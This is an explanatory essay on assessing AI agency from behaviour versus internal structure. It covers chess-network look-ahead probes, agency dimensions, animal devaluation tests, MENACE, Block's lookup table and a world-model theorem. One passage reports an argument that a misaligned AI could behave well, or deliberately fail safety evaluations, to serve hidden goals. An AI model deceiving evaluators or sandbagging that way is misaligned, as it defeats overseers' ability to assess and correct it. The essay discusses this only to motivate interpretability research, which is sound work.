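# Judging the Agency of AI Systems from Behaviour and from Internal Structure

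## What is scored, and the two kinds of evidence

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Philosophers have long attributed it to people and debated how far it extends to animals. AI researchers now also apply the term to software, especially language models that run programs, use tools and work through long tasks. Much recent writing treats agency as a matter of degree and divides it into several dimensions, such as persistence, planning and initiative. A system can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, it may plan well but do nothing until a person starts it. Evaluators can score a system on each dimension by observing its behaviour or by examining its internal structure, including how engineers built it and what it has learned, but the two kinds of evidence sometimes conflict.

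The chess program Leela Chess Zero, for example, uses a neural network that takes in a position and, in one pass, gives every legal move a probability. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested this network without the search program that normally works alongside it. In one of their puzzles, the player to move can force checkmate in two. The network gave the winning move a probability of 5.8% and ranked another move first. Anyone judging the network by its top-ranked move would conclude that it does not look even one step ahead.

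The network passes each position through 15 layers, and Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move it would favour if processing stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 positions in which the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the last, and called them forgotten puzzles. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, had already reported that the same network represents later moves in the best line of play, and that these representations affect its output. Sandmann and colleagues repeated those tests on the forgotten puzzles and found look-ahead there too. Anyone judging by the internals would conclude that the network looks ahead.

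A learned preference for safe moves, which grows in the late layers, seems to have overridden the right answer. When the researchers altered the network's internal activity to weaken that preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. A bad move is therefore poor evidence that the network cannot look ahead, and we cannot reliably predict its moves from the look-ahead found inside it. A single position is not enough to judge this either. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that its look-ahead varies a great deal between positions.

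### Five dimensions

Whether Leela's network plans is a question about one dimension of agency. The philosopher Leonard Dung distinguishes five in *Understanding Artificial Agency* and calls a system's scores on them its agency profile. He does not add the scores up. On his account, the claim that one system has more agency than another is literally true if the first scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. If each system scores higher than the other on some dimension, the speaker has to say which dimension they mean.

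| Dimension | What raises the score | Evidence accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | Seeking out some states and avoiding others; at the high level, goal-directed control | Behaviour for the minimal level; behaviour or algorithm for the high level |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a person's prompting; at the high level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Behaviour |
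| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's mediation | Behaviour |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over a long horizon | Algorithm, training or behaviour |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons, which takes beliefs and the ability to reflect on them | Behaviour, verbal reasoning, internal representations |

A system has minimal autonomy if it can start acting without being prompted. Animals and programs that run video game characters can do this, but a television does nothing until someone switches it on, and ChatGPT, in Dung's example, does nothing until someone types a prompt. High autonomy, which cats have, also requires enough learning for the system to acquire behaviours and goals that its designer never intended. Efficacy depends on how much a human is involved, from a person who does all the acting on the machine's advice, to one who supervises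 it, to nobody at all. A bare language model scores zero on efficacy because it only produces text. Software that runs the model every hour and lets it operate a computer would change both its autonomy and efficacy scores, so the result depends on whether a rater is scoring the model alone or the model together with that software.

At its minimal level, planning is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning that the system has learned to bring about states that are useful only for what they make possible later. Intentionality is the most demanding dimension. Dung proposes that a system has it if it has beliefs and can also consider its reasons as reasons and endorse or revise them. None of the five dimensions presupposes consciousness, but the other four all presuppose some goal-directedness, because a robot that moved entirely at random might start moving on its own and knock things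 over without pursuing any goal.

The minimal level of goal-directedness is easy to reach. Dung borrows the standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a goal when attributing that goal helps to predict, understand or control what the system does. Dennett calls treating a system this way the intentional stance. Bacteria meet the standard because they reliably avoid noxious stimuli. A chess program also meets it, because an opponent can sometimes predict its moves better by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. A pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state, so saying that it wants to get its sums right doesn't improve anyone's predictions.

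The high level requires goal-directed control, which means choosing actions by combining a representation of their outcomes with a representation of how valuable those outcomes are. A score at this level is therefore a claim about representations inside the system, and behaviour counts only as evidence of them. The minimal level requires only a useful pattern of goal pursuit, so no discovery about the system's internals could overturn a score at that level.

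### Goal-directed and habitual control

A system under goal-directed control keeps two kinds of information apart, namely what each action tends to bring about and how much each outcome is worth, and puts them together when it acts. The expected value of an action *a* is then

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and V(*o*) is the outcome's present value. The system takes the action with the highest total. Under habitual control, the contrasting arrangement, the system stores a value for the action itself, built up from past rewards, and acts on that. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, the distinction corresponds to one between forms of model-based and model-free learning.

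The two arrangements usually produce the same behaviour, but they differ when an outcome loses its value between training and test. Suppose that pressing a lever brings a food pellet 80% of the time, and that a pellet is worth 1. Both systems value pressing at 0.8. Then, while the lever is out of reach, the pellet becomes disgusting and is now worth −1. When the lever is available again, the goal-directed system calculates that pressing is worth −0.8 and doesn't press. The habitual system still has the old value of 0.8 stored, so it keeps pressing until new experience corrects that value.

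The outcome-devaluation test, which psychologists developed for animals, uses this difference. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of whether they pressed. They then conditioned an aversion to the lever food in one group and to the free food in the other. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the method as pairing eating the sucrose pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats were returned to the lever, which no longer produced food, those with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the others.

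The test must leave out the food because a rat that pressed and received a disgusting pellet could learn on the spot to stop. Without the food, the rat has to connect what it knew about the lever with what it has since learned about the food. The rats in the comparison group had also been ill, so illness alone would not explain a difference in pressing between the groups.

Rats can also fail the test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats given lithium chloride came to eat far fewer of the pellets than rats given ordinary salt solution, but both groups pressed equally often in the test without food. The lithium chloride group pressed less only when pressing produced pellets again. Whether an animal passes depends on its training. Dickinson argued that long training makes behaviour independent of its outcome because the animal no longer experiences how reward varies with its effort, and that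 the same activity can therefore be an action or a habit.

Passing the devaluation test is better evidence than failing it, because an agent that keeps responding may be acting from habit or may still want the outcome. Studies with people often devalue a food by letting participants eat their fill of it. In two such studies, most participants kept responding for the food afterwards, and the researchers inferred that a single day's training had been enough to form habits. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that the food had kept its appeal, since people who are full may still want something to take home. They ran a similar task with 107 students, using money so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Far fewer students kept responding, and those who did tended to be the ones for whom the devaluation had been less effective. The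 team found the same relationship when they reanalysed the two older datasets. Anyone who runs such a test on an AI system also needs to show that the outcome lost its value for the system.

### Three depths of inspection

A behavioural indicator is an observable pattern in what a system does, taken as evidence for a score on a dimension. A drop in lever pressing after devaluation is one example. For planning, an indicator might be that a system consistently passes up small gains for a larger, more distant one. In architectural inspection, evaluators instead judge the dimension from the system's internal structure. They may examine only the scaffold code, or also the network's design, or even the representations the network has learned.

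A scaffold is the ordinary software around a language model that gives it memory, tools, plans and a loop to act in. People wrote it and can read it. Leela's search program has a comparable role around the chess network. It explores possible moves, uses the network to estimate who would win from each position it reaches, searches the promising lines more, and plays the move it has visited most often. Knowing this is enough to establish some planning, and Dung makes the same judgment about the Go program AlphaGo because it simulates the game before it moves. The search program arguably has goal-directed control too, because it keeps the consequences of a move separate from the value of the resulting position. The behaviour agrees with the code here. Sandmann and colleagues report that, with enough search, the full engine finds the moves that the network alone drops.

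Network design covers what engineers fix before training, such as the number of layers and whether anything carries over from one step to the next. The design limits what a system can do. According to Dung, for example, a chatbot that cannot carry knowledge from one conversation to another is severely limited in its ability to plan over longer periods. But the design reveals little about what a network has learned in training. Leela's network is a stack of layers that ends in one part that rates moves and another that predicts the result of the game. It has no component for look-ahead, and a reader of the design would have had no reason to expect the trained network to look ahead.

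Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in the network's learned representations. These are patterns of internal activity, acquired in training, that carry information about something such as a future move or a goal's location. Programmers don't specify these patterns, so researchers need tools to find them.

### Probes and interventions

One instrument is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. A researcher runs the network on many inputs with known answers, records the activity, trains the classifier on part of the record, and checks its accuracy on the rest. Jenner and colleagues trained a simple probe that predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line.

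A probe can be accurate even if the network hasn't worked out the later move, because the network's activity also encodes the board position and the probe might be working out the move from that. To control for this, researchers commonly train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and credit training only with the difference in accuracy. Sandmann and colleagues used this control. Their probes predicted the later move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones, but probes on the random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so some of the gap between the two kinds of puzzle probably comes from the puzzles themselves.

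Even with good controls, a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. The probe would read a pattern just as accurately if the pattern had no effect on later layers. Researchers test for use with interventions, in which they change the internal activity and observe the output. Sandmann and colleagues used two kinds of intervention from the earlier work. In activation patching, they ran the network on a puzzle and again on a slightly altered board, for example with a piece added or removed. They then copied the activity for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how far the odds of the correct move fell. Patching the squares where future moves would land had unusually large effects. In ablation, they set one of 4,096 numbers to zero, the one that links the square of the later move to the square of the immediate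 move and lets information pass from the first to the second. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, this had a larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

In the mate-in-two puzzle, cutting that link lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead was therefore raising the probability of the right move, but other influences outweighed it. Information can be readable in a network without the network using it, and even information the network uses may not determine what it does.

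A finding about one network also may not carry over to another. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, since very different weights can serve the same goal. That seems too strong a conclusion for probes in general, because a probe like the one used on Leela reads one network's activity on known inputs, which is an easier problem. But the result is a good reason not to expect goals to look alike across systems.

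### How a score can depend on the rater

Two people can apply the same rubric to the same system and disagree. If a timer starts an agent every morning, one rater may count the agent as self-starting, while another may object that a person set the timer. The wording of minimal autonomy fits both readings. Such disagreement is the most familiar sense of rater-dependence. Statistical measures of agreement can quantify it, and clearer definitions and worked examples can reduce it.

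Even with a single rater who makes no mistakes, a result can also depend on modelling choices. One is which goal to test for. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a tennis player may aim to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it in under so many minutes, and that the same play may fit all of these goals. Another is which response to count. Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sucrose, either pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. After illness had devalued the sucrose, the rats performed less of the second action but no less of the first. Other rats, which had tasted the sucrose again before the test, did perform less of the first. In the group that had not tasted it again, whether the rats appeared sensitive to the devaluation therefore depended on which action the experimenter recorded. For architectural evidence,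 the corresponding choices include the kind of probe and the layer to read from. Perfect agreement between raters would not solve this problem, because they may all have inherited the same choice.

The evidence also depends on what the rater may see. A rater who sees only the chess network's moves has the blunder as evidence, and access to the activations adds the look-ahead. Restricted access matters more where a system has reason to behave differently under test. Dung writes that autonomy and efficacy show in overt behaviour, but he makes an exception for deception. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, and argues for looking inside partly because a system with misaligned goals could behave well, or fail a safety evaluation, when that served those goals.

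### Patterns of behaviour or inner causes

The choice of evidence reflects a disagreement about what agency is. At a symposium held by the research consortium IVADO in May 2026, one panel considered whether outwardly adequate behaviour is enough for agency or whether attributing agency requires access to a system's internal states. Facal (2026) records in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that the speakers did not agree.

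On one view, agency consists in patterns of behaviour. The best argument for this view starts from multiple realizability, the idea that different underlying structures can support the same capacity. A child's brain differs from an adult's, and an AI system differs far more from both, but it would be arbitrary to deny agency to a system that pursues its ends as people do merely because its internal structure is unfamiliar. The patterns are also real in a way that matters, because an observer who ignores them will make worse predictions. Floridi and Sanders explicitly tied agency to the level at which an observer describes a system. People who hold the view disagree about what it means for measurement. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that on Dennett's approach several attributions of goals can be equally valid, so no measurement of goal-directedness can be objective. Dung holds that minimal goal-directedness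 consists in objective patterns and does not exist only relative to an interpreter.

On the other view, agency requires the right kind of inner cause. The classic argument comes from Donald Davidson, who held that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. A man may have a good reason to leave a party, yet leave only because a friend dragged him out. If he had left for his own reason, his movements could have been the same, but their cause would have been different. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define an agent by its internal architecture. They similarly argue that a sponge larva swimming towards a reef differs fundamentally from a grain of sand carried by the current, even if the two follow a similar path. Ned Block's imagined machine, which finds every reply in a stored table, raises the same problem for behavioural tests of intelligence. Facal reports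 that at the symposium the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi applied this reasoning to large language models. She argued that they reproduce patterns found in text, and that their resemblance to agents does not show that they have beliefs or intentions.

Leela's network is awkward for both views. A defender of behavioural patterns can point to the network's later moves, because Sandmann and colleagues kept only those forgotten puzzles in which the network, once someone has played the first winning move for it, gives each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50%. A rater would have to look one move later to find this pattern. A defender of inner causes can point to the look-ahead, but it did not produce the move that the network chose. Requiring an inner cause does not by itself settle whether a cause that did not determine the move should count towards the score.

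## Machines that behave alike but are built differently

The inside of Leela's network suggested more planning than the move did, but the reverse can also happen. An early example is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which the AI researcher Donald Michie built from 304 matchboxes in 1961 because he had no ready access to a computer.

Each box stands for one layout of the board that MENACE can face on its turn. Rotations and mirror images share a box, which reduces the number of boxes needed. The boxes contain coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square. To make a move, a human operator finds the box that matches the board, shakes it, and plays the square whose bead rolls to the front. After a win, the operator returns each drawn bead to its box with three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator returns it with one more, and after a loss, the operator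 leaves it out.

Suppose a box holds four beads in each of three colours, so each move has a probability of 1/3. If a green bead comes out and MENACE wins, the box then holds seven green beads out of 15, and the probability of green rises to 47%. If MENACE loses, three green beads remain out of 11, and the probability falls to 27%. Over many games, losing moves become rare. An opponent in another room who heard only the moves would notice that strategies that used to beat MENACE no longer worked.

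### Levels of abstraction

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders discuss MENACE in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They wanted to say which systems can be moral agents without first deciding which have minds, so they gave three criteria for agency that mention no mental states. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous if it can also change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

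Someone who sees only the games can credit MENACE with all three. It responds to the opponent's moves, its responses are not dictated by those moves, and its way of playing changes with experience. The case is weaker for someone who can see inside the boxes. MENACE does nothing until the operator shakes a box, and the operator follows the same instructions in the last game as in the first. The change in its play now looks like a change in the number of beads under a fixed rule, rather than a change of rules.

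Floridi and Sanders explain the difference using levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is the set of features an observer chooses to record about a system, called observables, and the values each can take. For MENACE, an observer could record only the moves and results of a series of games, or could include the contents of every box. On this view, a claim about agency is incomplete until the speaker states the level, much as a claim about speed needs a frame of reference.

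Even when the level is stated, the observer must use some judgement. An observer could treat the bead counts as MENACE's state or, because they fix the probability of each move, as its rules. If they are rules, opening the boxes shows the rules changing. Two observers could therefore agree on every bead count and still disagree about whether MENACE is adaptable at the lower level.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, used the same levels to argue that people and computers differ. They compared the user's view of an artificial agent with the designer's view, and imagined a table that controls everything the agent does. If nothing can modify the table, they argue, the designer can distinguish the agent from a human being, and the agent is not a moral agent. If the agent can rewrite the whole table, it may meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria, but its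 designer still has a strong moral responsibility for its behaviour. MENACE seems to fall between these two cases, because play changes its beads but cannot change the instructions for adding and removing them.

In *Un-making Artificial Moral Agents* (2008), Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller argue that distinguishing levels does not settle whether a computer system is a moral agent. They also think some levels are dangerous out of context, because they hide the people who create and deploy the system. At the level of play, for example, a description of MENACE leaves out both Michie and the operator.

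Floridi and Sanders answer part of this by separating accountability from responsibility. An artificial agent can be accountable, as the source of a good or bad outcome, while the people behind it remain responsible. A defender can add that observers choose levels for a purpose and that others can criticise the choice. An opponent preparing for the next game needs to know that MENACE learns from its defeats, but does not need the bead counts. Someone deciding whom to blame for a harmful machine needs a level that includes its designer. These replies deal fairly well with the charge that the method excuses designers. They help less when a rater only wants to say how much of an agent a system is, because that purpose does not determine which level to use.

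### Block's table of conversations

MENACE's boxes amount to a lookup table with an entry for each board. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a lookup table for conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against a behavioural account of intelligence that grew out of Alan Turing's test. On this account, a machine is intelligent if it has the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever a judge types. The word "capacity" excludes a machine that gets through one conversation by luck. A machine using Block's table would have the full capacity and still seem to have no intelligence.

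If the test lasts an hour, only a finite number of typed conversations can fit into it. Block supposes that programmers have listed all the ones in which the machine's side makes sense. The judge types an opening remark, and the machine searches the list for a conversation that starts with that remark and prints its second line. When the judge answers, the machine searches for a conversation that starts with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. This continues until the hour is up. Every reply is sensible because a person approved it in advance, but the machine only matches strings of characters.

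Block concluded that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in the replies belongs to its programmers. If he is right, two systems can have the same capacity for conversation even though only one is intelligent, so intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, a view Block calls psychologism. Much the same argument applies to agency. A table that listed a good action for every possible situation would pass any behavioural test of planning or goal-directedness, even though nothing in it would compare one outcome with another.

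Such a table would be enormous. Suppose the judge types only 1,000 characters in the hour, using 26 letters and a space. There are 27^1000, or about 10^1431, possible strings, and the machine needs answers ready for all of them. Most of these strings are gibberish, so a fairer estimate would count only plausible English. If each character adds about one bit of uncertainty, which is close to Claude Shannon's estimate for English text, the number falls to 2^1000, or about 10^301. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each entry took one atom, the table would use them all by about the judge's 266th character, after three or four sentences.

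Many people therefore reply that no such machine could exist. The essay *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* grants that an infinite table of precomputed responses could impersonate an agent in any situation, but adds that the limited memory of real machine-learning models rules this out. Block had anticipated this reply. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold for every conceivable machine, including those nobody could build. Amending the claim so that behaviour counts only when a system of reasonable size produces it adds a condition about the inside of the system.

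Block's answer succeeds against the definition, but someone rating a real system can still use the argument from size. If a system behaves well in far more situations than it could store answers for, it is not looking up each answer. The strength of this argument depends on how many situations the test covers. In noughts and crosses, 304 entries are enough for a lookup table, and a short benchmark with fixed questions is closer to that game than to an hour of open conversation. Even a test wide enough to rule out a lookup table leaves open which compact mechanism the system uses, because different compact mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour.

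### A planner and its imitators

Psychologists met this problem in the two-step task, which they use to separate planning from habit without devaluing a reward, as the devaluation test does. The task can be pictured as a hallway with two doors. The left door usually leads to a red room and the right door to a blue room, but sometimes a door leads to the other room instead. In the original version, the usual transition happens on 70% of trials. Each room offers two options, and each option's chance of giving a reward drifts slowly between 25% and 75%. The player chooses one, gets a reward or nothing, and starts again in the hallway.

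Trials with a rare transition help distinguish a simple model-free learner from a planner. Suppose a player takes the left door, lands in the blue room and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner strengthens whatever choice came before a reward, so it becomes more likely to take the left door again. A planner tends to switch to the right door, because the reward raises its estimate of the blue room's value and, in its model of the doors, the right one is more likely to lead there.

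The planner calculates each door's expected value, as in goal-directed control. Suppose both rooms start with a value of 0.5, a reward raises the blue room's value to 0.75, and the usual transition has a probability of 0.8. The left door is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55, and the right door is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70. Researchers record how often players repeat their last choice after each kind of trial. They have commonly taken one pattern as the mark of model-based planning, in which a reward makes repetition more likely after a usual transition and less likely after a rare one.

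Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated several learners to see which of them would show this pattern. Planning hardly increased reward in the original task, where their planner won on 55.7% of trials and their simple learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also reports simulations in which planning did not improve accuracy. People who know the rules often plan anyway, but animals are less willing to use a demanding strategy that brings little extra reward. Akam and colleagues therefore also studied a reduced version, with transition probabilities of 80% and 20% and a single option in each room. One room gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the rooms swap these rates from one block of trials to the next. Here the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the simple learner on 59.4%.

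They then gave a model-free learner a richer description of its situation. The "reward-as-cue" learner starts each trial with one of four cues, which combine the room it was in last time with whether it got a reward there. For each cue, it learns by trial and error which door tends to lead to a reward. It is in effect a version of MENACE with four boxes. It learns to take the left door after a reward in the red room or no reward in the blue room, and the right door after the other two cues. The table shows what each learner tends to do after a trial on which it chose the left door.

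| What happened last time | Simple model-free learner | Planner | Reward-as-cue learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red room (usual), reward | Repeats | Repeats | Repeats |
| Red room (usual), no reward | Switches | Switches | Switches |
| Blue room (rare), reward | Repeats | Switches | Switches |
| Blue room (rare), no reward | Switches | Repeats | Repeats |

The four-cue strategy works because a reward in the red room suggests that red is currently the better room, which makes the left door the better choice. In the reduced task, the correct door is rewarded on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of trials and the wrong one on 32%. The learner can learn which door to choose after each cue without representing where either door leads. It therefore lacks goal-directed control, although the standard analysis would classify it as a planner.

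A longer record of choices can expose the imitation. The planner's choices depend on many past trials, with older trials mattering less, while the reward-as-cue learner's depend only on the last trial. Akam and colleagues built a second imitator that passes this check too. Their "latent-state" learner keeps a running estimate of which room is currently better, updates it by Bayes' rule, and uses a fixed rule to choose the door for that room, without looking ahead to evaluate the doors. Its choices resembled the planner's even over many trials, and it earned about as much reward. The team could still tell the two apart by fitting a mathematical model of each strategy to the data and checking which made the observed choices more probable. But this works only if someone has thought of the imitator and included it in the comparison.

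Even the plain learner with no extra cues sometimes looked like a planner in the reduced task, because of what it had learned before each trial. When the learner strongly prefers one door, that door is usually the right one, and choosing the right door makes two results more common: a usual transition with a reward, and a rare transition without one. Trials with those results therefore tend to start with a stronger preference, which makes the learner more likely to repeat its choice. This produces the planner's pattern even though the transition had no effect on what was learned. Akam and colleagues removed this false signal by adding to the analysis whether each choice had been correct. They consider the effect too weak in the original task to undermine the published studies of people, and they regard the evidence that instructed people plan as strong. The imitators are a bigger worry with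 animals that have had long training, which gives them plenty of time to learn which cues predict reward.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) later changed the task to block such strategies. From time to time the transition probabilities reverse, so that the left door starts to lead mostly to the blue room. A fixed rule that links a reward in the red room to the left door then fails, while a planner can update its knowledge of the doors. To imitate a planner, a learner would have to track where each door currently leads, which is most of what a world model of this small environment would contain.

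### From behaviour back to structure

If a harder task requires imitators to carry more of the planner's information, then sufficiently demanding behaviour might require some structure in whatever produces it. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant raised this possibility in a short 2019 post, *Does Agent-like Behavior Imply Agent-like Architecture?* He did not define agent-like behaviour or agent-like architecture precisely, and treated finding definitions that would make the answer true and useful as part of the problem. One candidate for an agent-like architecture was a system that has a world model and a goal, and searches its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will reach the goal.

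Garrabrant did not accept a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because somebody has to fill in the table, and perhaps only a process with an agent-like architecture could do so correctly. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the architecture to lie in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to the observer's attention. Block's machine fits this version, since its programmers did the thinking. But the allowance weakens the conjecture considerably. Every artefact, even a thermostat, has people somewhere in its history, so a rater learns little about a machine from the fact that an agent was involved in its history. *Agent structure problem*, a page on later work, still describes the idea as a "pre-formal" conjecture, and says it became popular after John Wentworth published his own version and offered a bounty for progress.

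Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) establishes only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimises disorder in its environment follows a deterministic policy. This policy could be to take the same action in every state. The theorem is often taken to show something much stronger, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues set out to prove a more informative result about the world model, which is one of the ingredients on Garrabrant's list.

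The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities do not change over time. Every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state, and its policy is deterministic and depends on the history so far and a given goal. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

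The theorem does not require a perfect agent. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible policy. An outsider who can question the policy can then estimate each transition probability with an error of at most

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ].

Here *p* is the true probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, which Richens and colleagues write as P_ss′(*a*), and *p̂* is the outsider's estimate of it. The maximum goal depth *n* must be greater than 1. The failure rate *δ* ranges from 0, for an agent that does as well as possible, to 1, for an agent with no guaranteed success. The error shrinks as the agent fails less or handles deeper goals.

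The doors of the reduced two-step task, without the rewards, give an example. Let *s* be the hallway, *a* the left door and *s′* the red room, so that *p* = 0.8. For an agent with depth *n* = 201 and failure rate *δ* = 0.1, the numerator is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and the denominator is 200 × 0.9 = 180. The square root of 0.32/180 is about 0.042, so the estimate of *p* must fall between roughly 0.76 and 0.84. If *δ* is 0.5 at the same depth, the error can be as large as 0.057. An agent with that failure rate would need to handle depth 361 to reduce the bound to 0.042.

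The estimate comes from a series of bets. In each, the outsider gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can go left first and then reach the red room on at most *k* of 100 tries at the left door, or go right first and then reach it on more than *k*. The first move shows which alternative the agent is pursuing. The 100 tries correspond to depth 201, because each try takes two sub-goals and the first move takes one.

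At *k* = 79, "more than 79" has a 56% chance of success and "at most 79" has 44%. An agent with *δ* = 0.1 cannot choose an alternative whose chance of success is less than 90% of the better one's, so it must go right. At *k* = 80, the chances are 46% for "more than 80" and 54% for "at most 80", so it must go left. An outsider who raises *k* from 0 to 100 will therefore see the first move change at exactly 80, and 80/100 gives the correct probability. The bound of 0.042 is for the worst case, and the actual error can be smaller.

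Watching the agent pursue one ordinary goal would reveal far less. With three states and two actions, there are only eight deterministic policies that respond to the current state alone, so knowing which one an agent follows gives at most three bits. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state need not reveal anything about the size of a transition probability. If asked to reach the red room next, such an agent takes the left door whether that door leads there 80% or 51% of the time, as long as the right door leads there less often.

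Even a capable agent can be ignorant of rare events. If a door led to some third room once in a thousand tries, the error bound for an agent with *n* = 201 and *δ* = 0.1 would be about 0.003, three times the event's probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. The method can still work when an agent falls short of the assumptions. In experiments with random environments of 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues used agents that failed some goals completely. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

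*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The extension requires *δ* to be below 1/2, because an agent that chose between the two alternatives by tossing a fair coin would always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing about the doors.

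### Whether a lookup table contains a world model

Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error, and prove that the agent's policy determines one. They state that the result does not establish what the agent uses the information for, such as planning. Nor does the theorem show that the agent contains a map that it consults as it acts, though the word "model" suggests one. Since a network's policy is a function of its internal activity, the information has to be present somewhere in that activity, but it could be spread across many parts without a separate module.

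The proof by Cifuentes shows that the agent may make little use of the information. In the partially observed case, an agent can pursue these goals optimally by using its knowledge of the world only for its first move, a choice between two bets, and then wandering at random. The goals have no deadline, so the agent will eventually go through the left door 100 times, and nothing it does after the first move improves its chances. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result also depends on goals that refer to the true states of the environment. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always received the same observation could be optimal without knowing anything about the doors.

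A lookup table can satisfy the theorem. For the bets about the left door, it needs 101 entries, one for each value of *k* from 0 to 100. The entries for 0 to 79 contain "right" and the entries for 80 to 100 contain "left". With a fixed instruction to keep returning to the hallway and going through the left door, the machine is optimal for all 101 goals. The theorem as stated requires competence at every goal up to depth *n*, but the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small family of goals like these. An outsider who queries the machine will recover the probability of 0.8 from the point where the entries change from "right" to "left", although no entry contains that number and no part of the machine computes it.

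A table that covered every goal would be too large to build. Cifuentes gives the number of goals of depth *n* with two alternatives as on the order of 2 to the power 2*n*|S||A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With three states, two actions and a depth of 201, that is 2^2412, or about 10^726. A real agent that could handle any goal in this range could not be storing the answers one by one, just as Block's machine could not fit into the universe. This argument depends on storage limits and not on the theorem. The theorem shows that the information is present, whatever the architecture, and the size of the table shows that a real system must hold it in a more compact form. Neither shows that this form is a model that the system searches.

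The method also requires the outsider to know the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues compare it with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives the world model from the policy and the goal. In the theorem, the outsider knows the goals because they set them. A rater may not know the goal of an animal, or of an AI system that may be pursuing something other than its instructions. If the rater sees it take the right-hand door, they may not know whether it is wrong about the doors or prefers the blue room.

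Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can also miss knowledge. An agent may have an accurate world model but plan badly with it. Its choices would then fail the test, though a probe might still find the model. Leela's forgotten puzzles are a similar case.

Intervening on the internals of machines can distinguish ones that no questions of this kind could tell apart. A planner that stores the number 0.8 and works out the better bet each time gives the same 101 answers as the table. If someone changes the table's entry for *k* = 60 from "right" to "left", only its answer to that question changes. If someone changes the planner's stored number from 0.8 to 0.5, its answers change for every *k* from 50 to 79, because it uses that number for every question.

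## Goal-directedness computed from a mouse's choices

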